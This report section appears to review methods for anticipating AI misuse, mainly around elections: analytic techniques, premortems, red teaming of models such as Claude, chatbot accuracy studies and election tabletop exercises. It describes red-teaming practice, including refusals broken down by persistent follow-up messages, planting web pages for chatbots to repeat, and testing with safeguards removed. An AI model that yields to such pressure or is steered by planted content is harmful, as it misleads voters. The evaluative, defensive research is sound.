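
### Do they improve judgement?

The best-known test of the analysis of competing hypotheses gives little support to the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly assigned half to a half-day course in the method and told them to use it. The other half didn't take the course until afterwards.

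Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers supplied each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5 to 45 percent, and twelve pieces of evidence, such as the language the man spoke. They also gave the probability that a member of each tribe would match each piece of evidence, so the problem had a correct answer. The most likely tribe had a 46 percent chance and the next had 31 percent.

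Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 percent) chose the correct tribe, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 percent). Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −24 to +29 percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method improved accuracy, but it can't rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

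The analysts' notes are more informative. Only three of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained ones. These shares mattered for the correct answer, but the method has no step for considering them. The trained analysts were also less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched their earlier work.

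Only five of the trained analysts judged the hypotheses by the evidence against them, as they had learned to do, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. This is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as a test of Heuer's idea. An organisation that wants to train its staff has less reason to discount the result, since these were professionals who had just taken the course. Dhami and colleagues also think counting both sides is the better strategy, because it uses all the relevant information.

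Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent, for instance in whether they added up to 100 percent. Both papers come from one experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In a separate trial, Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case. Students trained in the method did not differ from the others in how guilty they thought the suspect was, and both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect.

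Earlier results were mixed. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments with American military analysts, published in 2000. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the research organisation MITRE, comparing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. The method may therefore be most useful to beginners, who would include most staff at an AI company, but the sample was very small.

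Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) give two reasons to expect disappointing results. First, they argue that biases come in opposing pairs, so a technique that corrects one can easily produce the other. For example, an analyst who corrects for mirror-imaging by assuming that adversaries think differently may start to see exotic plots where the motive is ordinary. Second, they argue that breaking one judgement into many smaller ones gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent. The inconsistency that Dhami and colleagues found supports this second argument.

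None of these experiments tested whether the method helps people think of hypotheses. The researchers supplied all four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups considered all four. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a neat problem is unlikely to help with a messy real one. Their argument is convincing for weighing evidence, but less so for the first step, thinking of hypotheses, where a varied group might suggest one that a single analyst had missed.

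### Do they produce better ideas?

People often cite an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) as proof that premortems work, but the researchers did not measure whether people's explanations were correct. They compared the explanations people gave for events set in the past or the future, and for events described as certain or uncertain. Setting an event in the past made little difference, while describing it as certain led to longer explanations with more specific incidents. The popular version misstates this result as a finding that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying its causes.

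This is still mildly encouraging for work on misuse, because a specific incident usually involves someone doing something to someone else, a detail that vague warnings leave out. The result also suggests that the facilitator should say firmly that the scandal has happened, rather than ask what might cause one.

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence reports in three samples and found that 18 showed some use of a structured technique. These 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. The reviewers thought that one paper relied on a doubtful assumption that an explicit check could have exposed.

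The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Many of the 18 documents used alternative scenarios, and a document that sets out several scenarios will inevitably cover more outcomes than one that doesn't. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for topics that were already uncertain. The reviewers relied on their own judgement of quality and did not check whether the reports proved accurate. They also warned against applying their findings to intelligence work as a whole. Many of their interviewees complained that the techniques took too long.

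More recently, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models complete futures wheels for four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that arranges assisted dying. Each run used six copies of a model, each with a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The copies worked separately through three rounds. The models then picked out the harmful consequences and removed duplicates.

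Depending on the product, an average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which amounted to between 27 and 47 distinct risks. The researchers also asked 42 experts and 42 laypeople to fill in futures wheels, some with help from AI. Without AI, the experts together found 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. With AI, the experts found 23 to 32.

Other experts then rated the risks. Risks suggested by the models averaged between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5 for novelty, depending on the product, while those suggested by people mostly scored 2.3 or less. Different experts rated the two sets, so part of the gap may come from the raters. The models' scores were still only middling, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off after about 20 runs of the same model.

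The models' ideas were also vague about who would do what. For the assisted-dying app, the risks they listed included criminal exploitation and "coordinated exploitation campaigns". The researchers interviewed seven specialists, who added 19 risks that the models had missed across three of the products. One specialist warned that local governments might use the app to put pressure on vulnerable people, and that a grey market in drugs might develop around it. Those warnings are more useful for preventing misuse because they specify an actor or a method.

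Fröhling and colleagues recommend using models for breadth and experts for judgement, which fits these results well. But the study covered broad harms to society, many of which involve no misuse. The experts rated how plausible the risks seemed, and nobody has yet checked those risks against events.

### Comparison with 2024

Of the forecasts that preceded the 2024 elections, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, came closest to using these techniques. Goldstein, Sastry and four colleagues from OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford began with a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They used none of the five techniques, but they did divide the problem systematically, asking how language models might change the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations.

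| | Expected in 2023 | Recorded in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Actors** | More propagandists, of more kinds, including firms for hire | An Israeli company used ChatGPT to comment on India's elections; a former American police officer in Russia ran CopyCop |
| **Behaviour** | Larger campaigns, and new tactics such as personal chatbots | Large numbers of articles and comments; little sign of persuasion by chatbot |
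| **Content** | More persuasive messages that are harder to detect | No sign of greater persuasion; some rewording to avoid detection |

This is a good record for work that began so early. The team considered who would use the technology, which most of the later public warnings left out. Their forecast about persuasion was less accurate. FDD concluded that AI had not made Russian, Iranian or Chinese disinformation more persuasive, but seemed to have helped its makers produce more material, often of low quality. The claim about detection is hard to assess, because the cases that best avoided detection would not have been recorded.

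The team's division of the problem may deserve some of the credit, but so may its members' expertise and the time they spent. But they studied language models and covert operations, so they were not looking for cloned voices or for candidates who openly used AI to promote themselves. Dividing a subject into actors, behaviour and content makes it harder to overlook something inside it, but doesn't show whether the subject is too narrow.

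American intelligence agencies reached a similar view of the effects. In September 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, reported that AI was helping foreign governments speed up and improve parts of their influence operations but had not revolutionised them. By then the agencies could examine real cases, so the report provides little evidence about their ability to foresee misuse.

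The officials did explain what the danger depended on. Foreign operators would have to get around the restrictions on commercial AI tools without being noticed, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute the results effectively. The officials thought the operators were behind on all three. Because the officials stated these conditions openly, they are easy to check again, and some have already become less reassuring. An operator with a small, persuasive open model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained has no commercial restrictions to evade and no need to build a large model, although finding an audience may be as hard as before.

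## What can red teams discover before release?

A premortem or a matrix of hypotheses produces ideas about how people might misuse an AI system, while a red team tries those ideas on the system. Red teams are good at finding out whether a model will help with a misuse that somebody has already described. They are much worse at thinking of new misuses, and they can't show how many people will attempt a given one.

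Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American agencies later used red teams to test military plans and then computer networks.

### From brief to report

A red team looking for misuse usually receives a version of the model, the developer's usage rules and a brief listing the subjects to cover. Some teams have only the access an ordinary customer would have, while others can retrain the model or connect it to other software. Teams that test computer networks also agree on formal rules of engagement, which set out what they may do. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want AI red teams to do the same.

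The testers then play a user and try to get the model to do what that user wants. They may start with innocent questions and become more hostile. They repeat their prompts because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. They record what the model did and which rule, if any, it broke. The developer decides what to fix, and somebody repeats the test to see whether the fix worked. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is merely performative without this follow-up.

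A red team's successes don't show how common a misuse will be. Ten experts who spend a week trying to produce voter-suppression messages will probably get more of them than a million customers who never ask for any.

### Who should do the testing?

Goldstein and Sastry compare three arrangements for red teaming. A company's own employees know the model best and have the latest techniques for getting results from it. But they may know little about the field in question and tend to think alike. If they believe the company wants to release a product, they also have a reason to play down risks or avoid looking for new ones.

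Outside contractors bring wider expertise and are less likely to share the company's assumptions. They can also raise the alarm if it releases something dangerous. However, the company chooses them, and they usually have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that may discourage them from speaking out.

Under the third arrangement, an outside body such as a government AI institute oversees the work and arranges access for the testers. This makes the results more credible and avoids some duplication, since a researcher who tests models for three companies currently has to pass three sets of checks. Goldstein and Sastry compare this arrangement to the crash tests that an independent American institute runs on cars. But outsiders may lack the company's skill in drawing out its models' full capabilities, so they could clear a model that its own staff would have found dangerous. To address this, Goldstein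 and Sastry suggest placing auditors inside the company or having the company share its tools with them.

This comparison is based on incentives, not on a trial of the three arrangements. Contractors seem the most promising for finding new misuses, because a company can hire a former campaign manager for a month but is unlikely to employ one permanently. Independent oversight matters more for making a convincing claim that a model is safe. Goldstein and Sastry think governments could run a small number of compulsory tests and leave a wider range of less serious ones to the companies.

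### Models that test models

In automated red teaming, one model writes test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a person or another model judges the answers. This is much cheaper than hiring experts. It also exploits the fact that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Goldstein and Sastry cite an early study in which a model identified social groups that another model discussed in offensive ways.

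Automation increases the number of attacks more reliably than their variety. The models that filled in futures wheels eventually stopped producing distinct ideas, and automated testers may well run out of new attacks in a similar way. A judging model can also miss the same problems as the model it judges, so people still need to check a sample.

### Anthropic's election tests in 2024

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes a process that combined experts with automation. The company worked with outside specialists such as Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They looked for wrong or harmful answers that Claude gave to well-meaning questions, and for ways people could use Claude to break the company's rules.

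In the planning stage, Anthropic chose the subjects, including election administration, even treatment of candidates, and ways that bad actors might target voters or create disinformation. In the testing stage, the experts repeatedly asked Claude questions such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts or how someone in Cape Town can register to vote. They recorded the correct answer and whether a safeguard had intervened. In the review stage, they met Anthropic's staff to discuss gaps in its policies and decide what to fix first. One round showed that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave incorrect or outdated information about registration and voting requirements, and it led to about ten proposed remedies.

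Anthropic then gave a language model a handful of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. One set, on EU election administration, had more than 700. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 89 percent relevant. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily lie between 79 and 95 percent, so between about 35 and 150 of the 700 questions may have been irrelevant. Anthropic relied on the size of the set to compensate for this noise. That works for random errors, but if the model had been wrong about postal voting in one country, for example, more questions about it would only have repeated the mistake.

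The company measured the effects of two fixes. First, it added a line to Claude's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, saying that Claude's knowledge ended in August 2023. Claude then did 47.2 percent better on a test of whether it mentioned that limit when it should. Second, the company trained Claude further to refer people to authoritative sources, and how often it did so improved by 10.4 percent.

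The first result is more convincing because Anthropic also tested Claude 3 Opus without the system prompt. For the second, it compared Claude 3 Opus with the older Claude 2. These models differ in many ways, so the extra training may not explain the whole improvement.

Both figures concern honest questions from voters. Anthropic also built automated tests of whether Claude would refuse to write text for disinformation campaigns or political targeting, but it did not publish comparable figures for these tests. The exercise is therefore better documented on preventing errors than on preventing misuse.

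### What followed in 2024

Anthropic carried out more than a dozen rounds of expert testing in 2024, including before the elections in India, South Africa, Mexico and Britain. The violations it found around the American election can be compared with what the testers had looked for. They were mainly political campaigning, which Anthropic had already anticipated and banned. But the tests it described had concentrated on disinformation and the targeting of voters, so they could not have shown that campaigning would be more common than either.

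A red team told to imagine bad actors is unlikely to play a volunteer who wants help with an honest leaflet. The volunteer may not know that the rules forbid such help.

The French election exposed a different problem. On 9 June 2024, three days after Anthropic published its account of the tests, President Emmanuel Macron called a snap election. Claude's training data ended in April, so it could not give the new dates. Anthropic responded by making the limits of Claude's knowledge clearer in the system prompt and in a banner shown to users.

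The red team had already found the general problem that Claude gave outdated answers. Someone writing questions in the spring could not have included the dates of an election that had not been called, but could have asked what Claude would say if a government called an early election, which many countries allow. This would have tested the fix where it mattered most.

### The tests of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had made its misuse tests larger and published more of the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate. The test needs both kinds because a model that refused everything would pass the harmful half but fail every legitimate request. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to every prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent of them, which amounts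 to about one mistake.

A model that responds safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test could still fail on others. The usual 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 percent (3 ÷ 300), and that holds only if the test prompts resemble what real users would try. At a 1 percent failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the company may ban the user before the hundredth, but a determined propagandist is still a harder test than a list of single requests.

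Anthropic addressed part of this difference by simulating longer conversations, in which the user worked through the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. The company also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run such an operation without a human prompting each step. Its latest models refused almost every task with their training and safeguards in place. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

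Anthropic's rules had also changed since 2024. The company now treated creating campaign content as a legitimate use and banned campaigning only when it was deceptive. Much of what it had counted as misuse two years earlier was now permitted, so its later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations in which requests violating its election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent, or about five conversations if that share applies to the whole sample. The company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) concludes that misuse remained rare, even though about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics.

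### Were the answers right?

Outside organisations tested whether chatbots answered voters' questions correctly, which these figures don't cover. In an early example, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. Proof News reports that the testers judged Claude's answers inaccurate nearly half the time. Anthropic announced soon afterwards that it would try out a pop-up directing American users to a non-partisan voting site.

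Claude could search the web by 2026, but finding a page does not guarantee a correct answer. In September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated Sonnet 4.6's answers accurate 64 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the models did worse in Spanish. The same version of Claude therefore received very different scores, depending on the test:

| Test of Sonnet 4.6 | Result |
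|---|---|
| Responded appropriately to 600 harmful and legitimate requests | 99.8% |
| Responded appropriately in simulated influence operations | 90% |
| Searched the web when asked about the midterms | 95% |
| Answered election questions accurately | 64% |

A larger test followed in October, when the consultancy Dewey Square Group, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a total of 151,872 answers covering 63 races. McQue's (2026) report for the American broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, made the findings widely known.

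According to a summary of that report, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

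Anthropic objected that the testers had run some of their tests through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the public website and found them similar. This reply is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if people outside IFPG could examine the paired answers. ISD's figure also implies that about a third of Claude's answers fell short, which makes Anthropic's explanation look less likely. However, the two teams may have defined accuracy differently, and their agreement would be weaker evidence if ISD had also used the developer interface.

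NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three more messages. OpenAI objected that the experiment had deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent normal use. The same is true of almost any red-team exercise. The test therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots do this in normal use, but it did show that the refusals were easy to overcome.

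A chatbot can give an honest voter the wrong deadline without anyone misusing it, but deliberate misuse can produce the same outcome. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations were writing web content so that chatbots would repeat it. IFPG also found that chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources when asked about opponents' criticisms of candidates. A propagandist could exploit this without sending the chatbot a message, so a test made up of harmful requests would miss it.

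### When a model fails to do something

A model may fail a test only because nobody found the right prompt, which is the capability elicitation problem again. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which telling a model to take a deep breath improved its performance. A model may also fail because it refuses to use an ability it has.

Anthropic's influence-operation test shows why red teams need to distinguish refusal from inability. If Anthropic had tested only the models with safeguards, it would have recorded almost no completed tasks and learned very little about what the models could do if somebody got past those safeguards.

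When a model fails at a task, testers can give it suitable tools, let it try again, or train a copy specifically for the task. If it still fails, there is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Training a copy can itself be risky, because the copy may be more dangerous than the original and needs to be kept secure.

How much a failure proves depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the ability existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model can do something dangerous, and that the red team would discover the ability 60 percent of the time if it was there. The team finds nothing. The chance that the model has the ability is now

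0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. If the team would have discovered the ability 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A report that says only "we found no evidence of this capability" could describe either case. A developer could estimate its testers' success rate by training a harmless hidden behaviour into a copy of a model and counting how many teams find it.

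### Going beyond the list

A red team given a list of harms will usually test that list. In Anthropic's 2024 process, planners chose the subjects before the experts began, the experts compared the answers with existing policies, and the automated questions copied the experts' format. Each step is sensible, but together they make new forms of misuse hard to discover. A tester who notices a worrying use that breaks no rule may have nowhere to record it, and pursuing a hunch takes time away from the items the company is paying for. The findings led Anthropic to clarify its rules, though mainly on subjects it had already chosen.

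Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, summarise earlier research by Feffer and colleagues that distinguishes exercises with well-defined risks from those that leave the risks unclear or have the testers work them out from scratch. An open-ended brief can give testers a role and a goal instead of a harm to look for, such as winning a council election on a small budget, or making money quickly without worrying about the rules. With GPT-3, the second brief might well have led somebody to the medical spam that OpenAI had not anticipated. Although this is easy to say in hindsight, the experiment would have been inexpensive to run.

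Open-ended work has disadvantages. Different testers will find different things, so the results can't easily be used to compare the safety of two models. Many of the findings will be trivial, and it is hard to know when to stop. A list is better for checking that a known problem has not returned. A company could reserve perhaps a fifth of the testers' time for open-ended work and ask them to report any use that troubled them, whether or not it broke a rule. It could add the misuses they found to the list for the next model.

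The risks a red team finds also depend on who is on it. Women politicians would probably have raised sexualised deepfakes early on, while a team of network security specialists might have spent the whole week on malware.

### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has lost much of its original purpose. Military red teams questioned a whole plan, including its assumptions, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a single finished model. The researchers want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might exploit the product, and to continue until the system is retired.

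Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on red teams that attack computer networks. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an exercise or a search of the surrounding software for weak points, and none of the network papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers ignore this division and look for the weakest point. The gap is striking, though papers may be a poor guide to what companies do privately.

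A wider red-team exercise might reveal the value of measures like the dollar-a-month fee that discouraged anonymous voice cloning in India. Testing the voice model alone would not have revealed that anonymous sign-up was the problem, and testing a chatbot's refusals would not reveal that someone had planted false pages for it to find.

Narrow tests have some merit. A developer can repeat them on every new model, and it has far more control over its own model than over websites or telephone networks. Anthropic's testing also led to some changes outside the model, such as the election banner and manual audits of suspicious prompts. The criticism therefore applies more to what companies tend to measure than to everything they do.

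Some of the obstacles are organisational. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that organisations marginalised some red teamers and paid too little attention to users, so subtle risks to vulnerable people often went unnoticed until after release. They attribute this partly to resistance and inertia within the organisations. The sample is small, and some participants recruited others, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But companies outside China probably give this work to junior staff too.

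### Measuring uplift with people

When a red team gets harmful help from a model, it should then measure the marginal uplift, or how much the model adds to what people can do with ordinary tools. The clearest way is to randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same task and ordinary tools, let only one group use the AI system, and compare their success rates. The right comparison also depends on the feared misuse. Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the model with human experts if people fear it could replace a skilled hacker. If the fear concerns one narrow task, the best existing software is a fairer comparison.

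Human participants are important because a model's knowledge is useful only if somebody can apply it. People misunderstand good answers, believe bad ones and give up, and a written test of the model would not measure any of this.

A British study applied the same logic to ordinary voters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that about one in eight voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that chatbots increased people's political knowledge as much as the internet searches they would otherwise have done. This shows that an error rate alone can't establish whether a chatbot leaves people worse off. The finding is consistent with the October 2026 test, because someone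 can learn a good deal about immigration policy from a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline.

Comparisons can also make a system look more worrying. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television advert, but if the advert's effect is very small, the chatbot's may be small too.

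Misuse is harder to study in this way because researchers can't ethically equip real propagandists and watch what they do. Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless task that requires the same skill. For instance, volunteers could use either a chatbot or ordinary translation software to write 50 versions of a true notice about polling hours in a language they don't speak. Native speakers would then judge how many versions looked natural.

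Such experiments need more people than a typical red team has. If 20 percent of volunteers succeed without AI and 30 percent with it, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A trial with 25 in each group would probably miss it, and a company could then wrongly announce that its model provided no uplift.

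AI may also save a propagandist money without improving the work. Goldstein and Sastry cite a cost analysis of influence operations that considered how much of a model's output was usable and how likely the operation was to be discovered. In a simple version, a person charges $1 to write a comment, or 10 cents to check one that a model has written almost for free. If a quarter of the model's comments are usable, each usable one costs 40 cents. If only one in 20 is usable, each costs $2, and hiring the writer would be cheaper. The break-even point is one in ten. An experiment could measure the usable share directly, but the volunteers would need enough time to practise, since a real operator could spend weeks learning to get usable comments from the model.

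## What do scenario planning and tabletop exercises add?

Red teams examine an AI system, but the damage from misuse also depends on how officials, police and journalists respond. Scenario planners test a plan against several plausible futures. In a tabletop exercise, people role-play one crisis while the organisers reveal events step by step. The exercises held before the 2024 American election probably helped some officials respond faster, although most of the evidence comes from people who ran them or took part. The exercises were much less useful for discovering new misuses.

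### Building the scenarios

Planners start from a decision, because "the future of AI" is too broad a subject to plan for. Suppose a state election office must decide in the spring how to spend a small budget before a November vote. Its staff list the forces that could affect the vote, such as the price of voice cloning, staff turnover, the closeness of the race and the police help they can expect. They then set aside any force that matters little or whose direction is already clear. The price of voice cloning, for example, drops out because it will be low in every scenario.

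The staff keep the two forces that seem both important and uncertain, which here are how deceivers will reach people and whether the loser will accept the result. Two possible answers to each question give a grid of four futures. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes this kind of grid as a common method.

| | Loser concedes quickly | Loser disputes the result |
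|---|---|---|
| **Deception mostly in public posts** | Fake videos circulate until the vote, then interest fades | Fabricated footage of ballot handling feeds lawsuits for weeks |
| **Deception mostly in private calls and messages** | Some voters get the wrong polling date and few report it | Fake instructions reach staff during a recount |

The office then tests each possible measure against all four futures. Software that monitors social media helps only in the top row. A rule that staff must call back on a known number before following an instruction matters most in the bottom right. A network of reporters, clergy and party chairs who can spread a correction within an hour helps in all four.

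A forecaster would give each future a probability that others could score after the election. The planner's four scenarios have no probabilities, but they fail if they leave out a future that would have changed the plan.

The two methods work well together. Suppose the software and the network cost the same. The software would prevent $100,000 of damage if the deception is mostly public and none if it is mostly private, while the network would prevent $30,000 either way. The software is the better purchase only if the chance of mostly public deception is above 30 percent. The office therefore needs to estimate that chance, but it needn't forecast whether the loser will concede. This illustrates Convergence Analysis's argument that scenarios can identify the right questions to forecast.

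A grid with two forces leaves out a great deal, but with more forces the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of competition law and AI whose factors allowed 486 combinations, and another study whose 14 factors allowed more than 15 million. The second team used software to reduce these to four scenarios. The software relied on experts' forecasts, so the scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts.

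### Arizona, December 2023

Arizona's secretary of state held an exercise in Mesa on 15 and 16 December 2023. The office offered places to all 15 counties, and representatives of OpenAI and Microsoft came to explain the technology, according to its *Arizona SOS holds first in a series*. The Brennan Center, the Institute for the Future and a consultancy called the Elections Group helped run it. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) reports that people from 14 counties took part.

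The slides for *Arizona Statewide Election Security TTX 2023* (2023) describe a tabletop exercise in which ten teams ran elections in invented counties. Each team had an imaginary $30,000 to spend on protection, such as staff training or backup telephones, and the organisers deliberately made this too little to buy everything. In the first phase, 15 minutes of play represented a month before the election. In the second, four and a half minutes represented an hour of Election Day. The agenda allowed about three hours of play.

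Facilitators gave the teams "injects", which were mock news reports, phone calls, emails and social media posts. CyberScoop's *Training days* describes several deepfakes the organisers made. One was the secretary of state's opening remarks. In another, a cloned voice from the secretary's office asked for the passwords to voter registration databases. An AI-generated picture showed the office's head of information security planting a bomb at the company that prints the ballots.

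Participants mostly did not learn which material was AI-generated until the end of the second day. By then, many were asking callers for credentials and confirming information in group chats with state officials and police.

Harris and colleagues turned the exercise into a planning guide, published in May 2024. They sort AI attacks into those that mislead the public, those that trick election workers and those that harass them. Most of the seven preparations they recommend, such as securing accounts, meeting local reporters and consulting a lawyer, would be sensible even without AI. They also set election offices a target of posting a correction on their website and all their social media accounts in under 30 minutes, which an office can easily test.

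### Five more states

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, ran exercises in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio between April and July 2024. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) describes the four teams in each exercise. One focused on election officials and another on outsiders such as journalists and technology companies. A "blue sky" team could imagine unlimited resources. A team of "disruptors" invented new threats, which entered the discussion midway.

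Jackson and colleagues sorted the threats into eight categories, and several organisations later recorded events that resemble them. In 2024, election offices reported spam and phishing most often, according to *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024) from MS-ISAC, a body through which state and local governments share threat information. Reinstein and Deliso (2024) report that Milwaukee had to rerun about 31,000 absentee ballots. The Brennan Center's *Preparation Kept Bomb Threats from Disrupting the 2024 Elections* (2025) counts at least 227 bomb threats against polling places and election offices on Election Day and in the days after.

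| Threat in the exercises | Closest events in 2024 | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic misrepresentation in political messages | Deepfakes of Harris and other candidates | Central |
| False information about how to vote | New Hampshire calls; texts that gave the wrong polling place by mistake | Cloned voice in the calls |
| False claims of official misconduct | Russian videos of torn ballots and illegal voting | None reported |
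| Conspiracy theories about real errors | Milwaukee's rerun gave them an opening | None reported |
| Impersonation of election officials | Phishing emails that posed as known people or bodies | Unclear |
| AI spam or interference with the process | Ordinary spam; no reported flood of AI-written complaints | Unclear |
| Threats to people and buildings | Bomb threats; explosive devices on ballot drop boxes | None reported |
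| Refusal to certify results | Little test, after a decisive presidential result | None reported |

The categories are broad and several of the threats had already occurred by 2020, so this record is less impressive than it looks. Luck also contributed to the outcome in the last row. The Brennan Center notes that Trump's clear victory and Harris's prompt concession helped to avoid a long dispute. Trump had alleged cheating in Philadelphia on the afternoon of Election Day, but his claims essentially stopped once results came in, as Alabama Public Radio's *Bomb threats disrupted what was otherwise relatively smooth voting on Election Day* (2024) reports. If Trump had narrowly lost, the plans for certification might have faced a much harder test.

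In a White House drill in December 2023, senior officials spent nearly an hour on an imagined Chinese deepfake showing a Senate candidate destroying ballots (Lyngaas, *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise*). They weren't sure whether to tell the public about it if they couldn't prove that China had made it. They preferred to let state officials address the public, and no federal agency volunteered to take the lead.

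In October 2024, a Russian-made video used a human actor to show somebody apparently tearing up Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The drill's scenario therefore matched the false claim but not the country, and probably not the technology. The division of labour still worked. AP reports that county officials called the video a fake within three hours, and federal agencies publicly blamed Russia the next day in a joint statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024). The drill may have sped up that statement, but nobody has shown that it did.

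### Were the participants right about AI?

Participants in the five states quickly dismissed one scenario, in which a fake secretary of state calls to announce new rules for provisional ballots. They said major changes never arrive by personal phone call, and some said they would have checked with colleagues in a group chat. They thought someone was more likely to impersonate a lesser-known local official in a call to temporary poll workers.

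Their judgement is reasonable for a caller who announces a new rule, but less so for one who wants a password. MS-ISAC describes attackers who steal genuine email conversations and quote them to seem familiar. In 2025, somebody cloned US secretary of state Marco Rubio's voice and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to The Conversation's *Marco Rubio impersonator contacted officials using AI voice deepfakes*. These cases show that people consider impersonation worth trying, but they don't show that it usually works.

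The participants were also predicting their own behaviour. In Arizona, checking became widespread only over the two days of the exercise, which suggests that it was not yet a habit. But people may accept a strange call during an exercise because they assume it is part of the exercise. An office could get better evidence by arranging unannounced test calls.

Even very careful offices could leave a state exposed. If 100 offices each have a 98 percent chance of catching a fake call and act independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is fooled (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Group chats are valuable partly because one suspicious clerk can warn the other 99, so the offices no longer act independently.

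Jackson and colleagues also concluded that AI mostly worsens existing problems. This fits the 2024 elections well, since the most serious disruption came from bomb threats. However, their threat categories made that conclusion likely. Seven of the eight describe harms that don't require AI, so almost any new technique would count as a worse version of an old problem.

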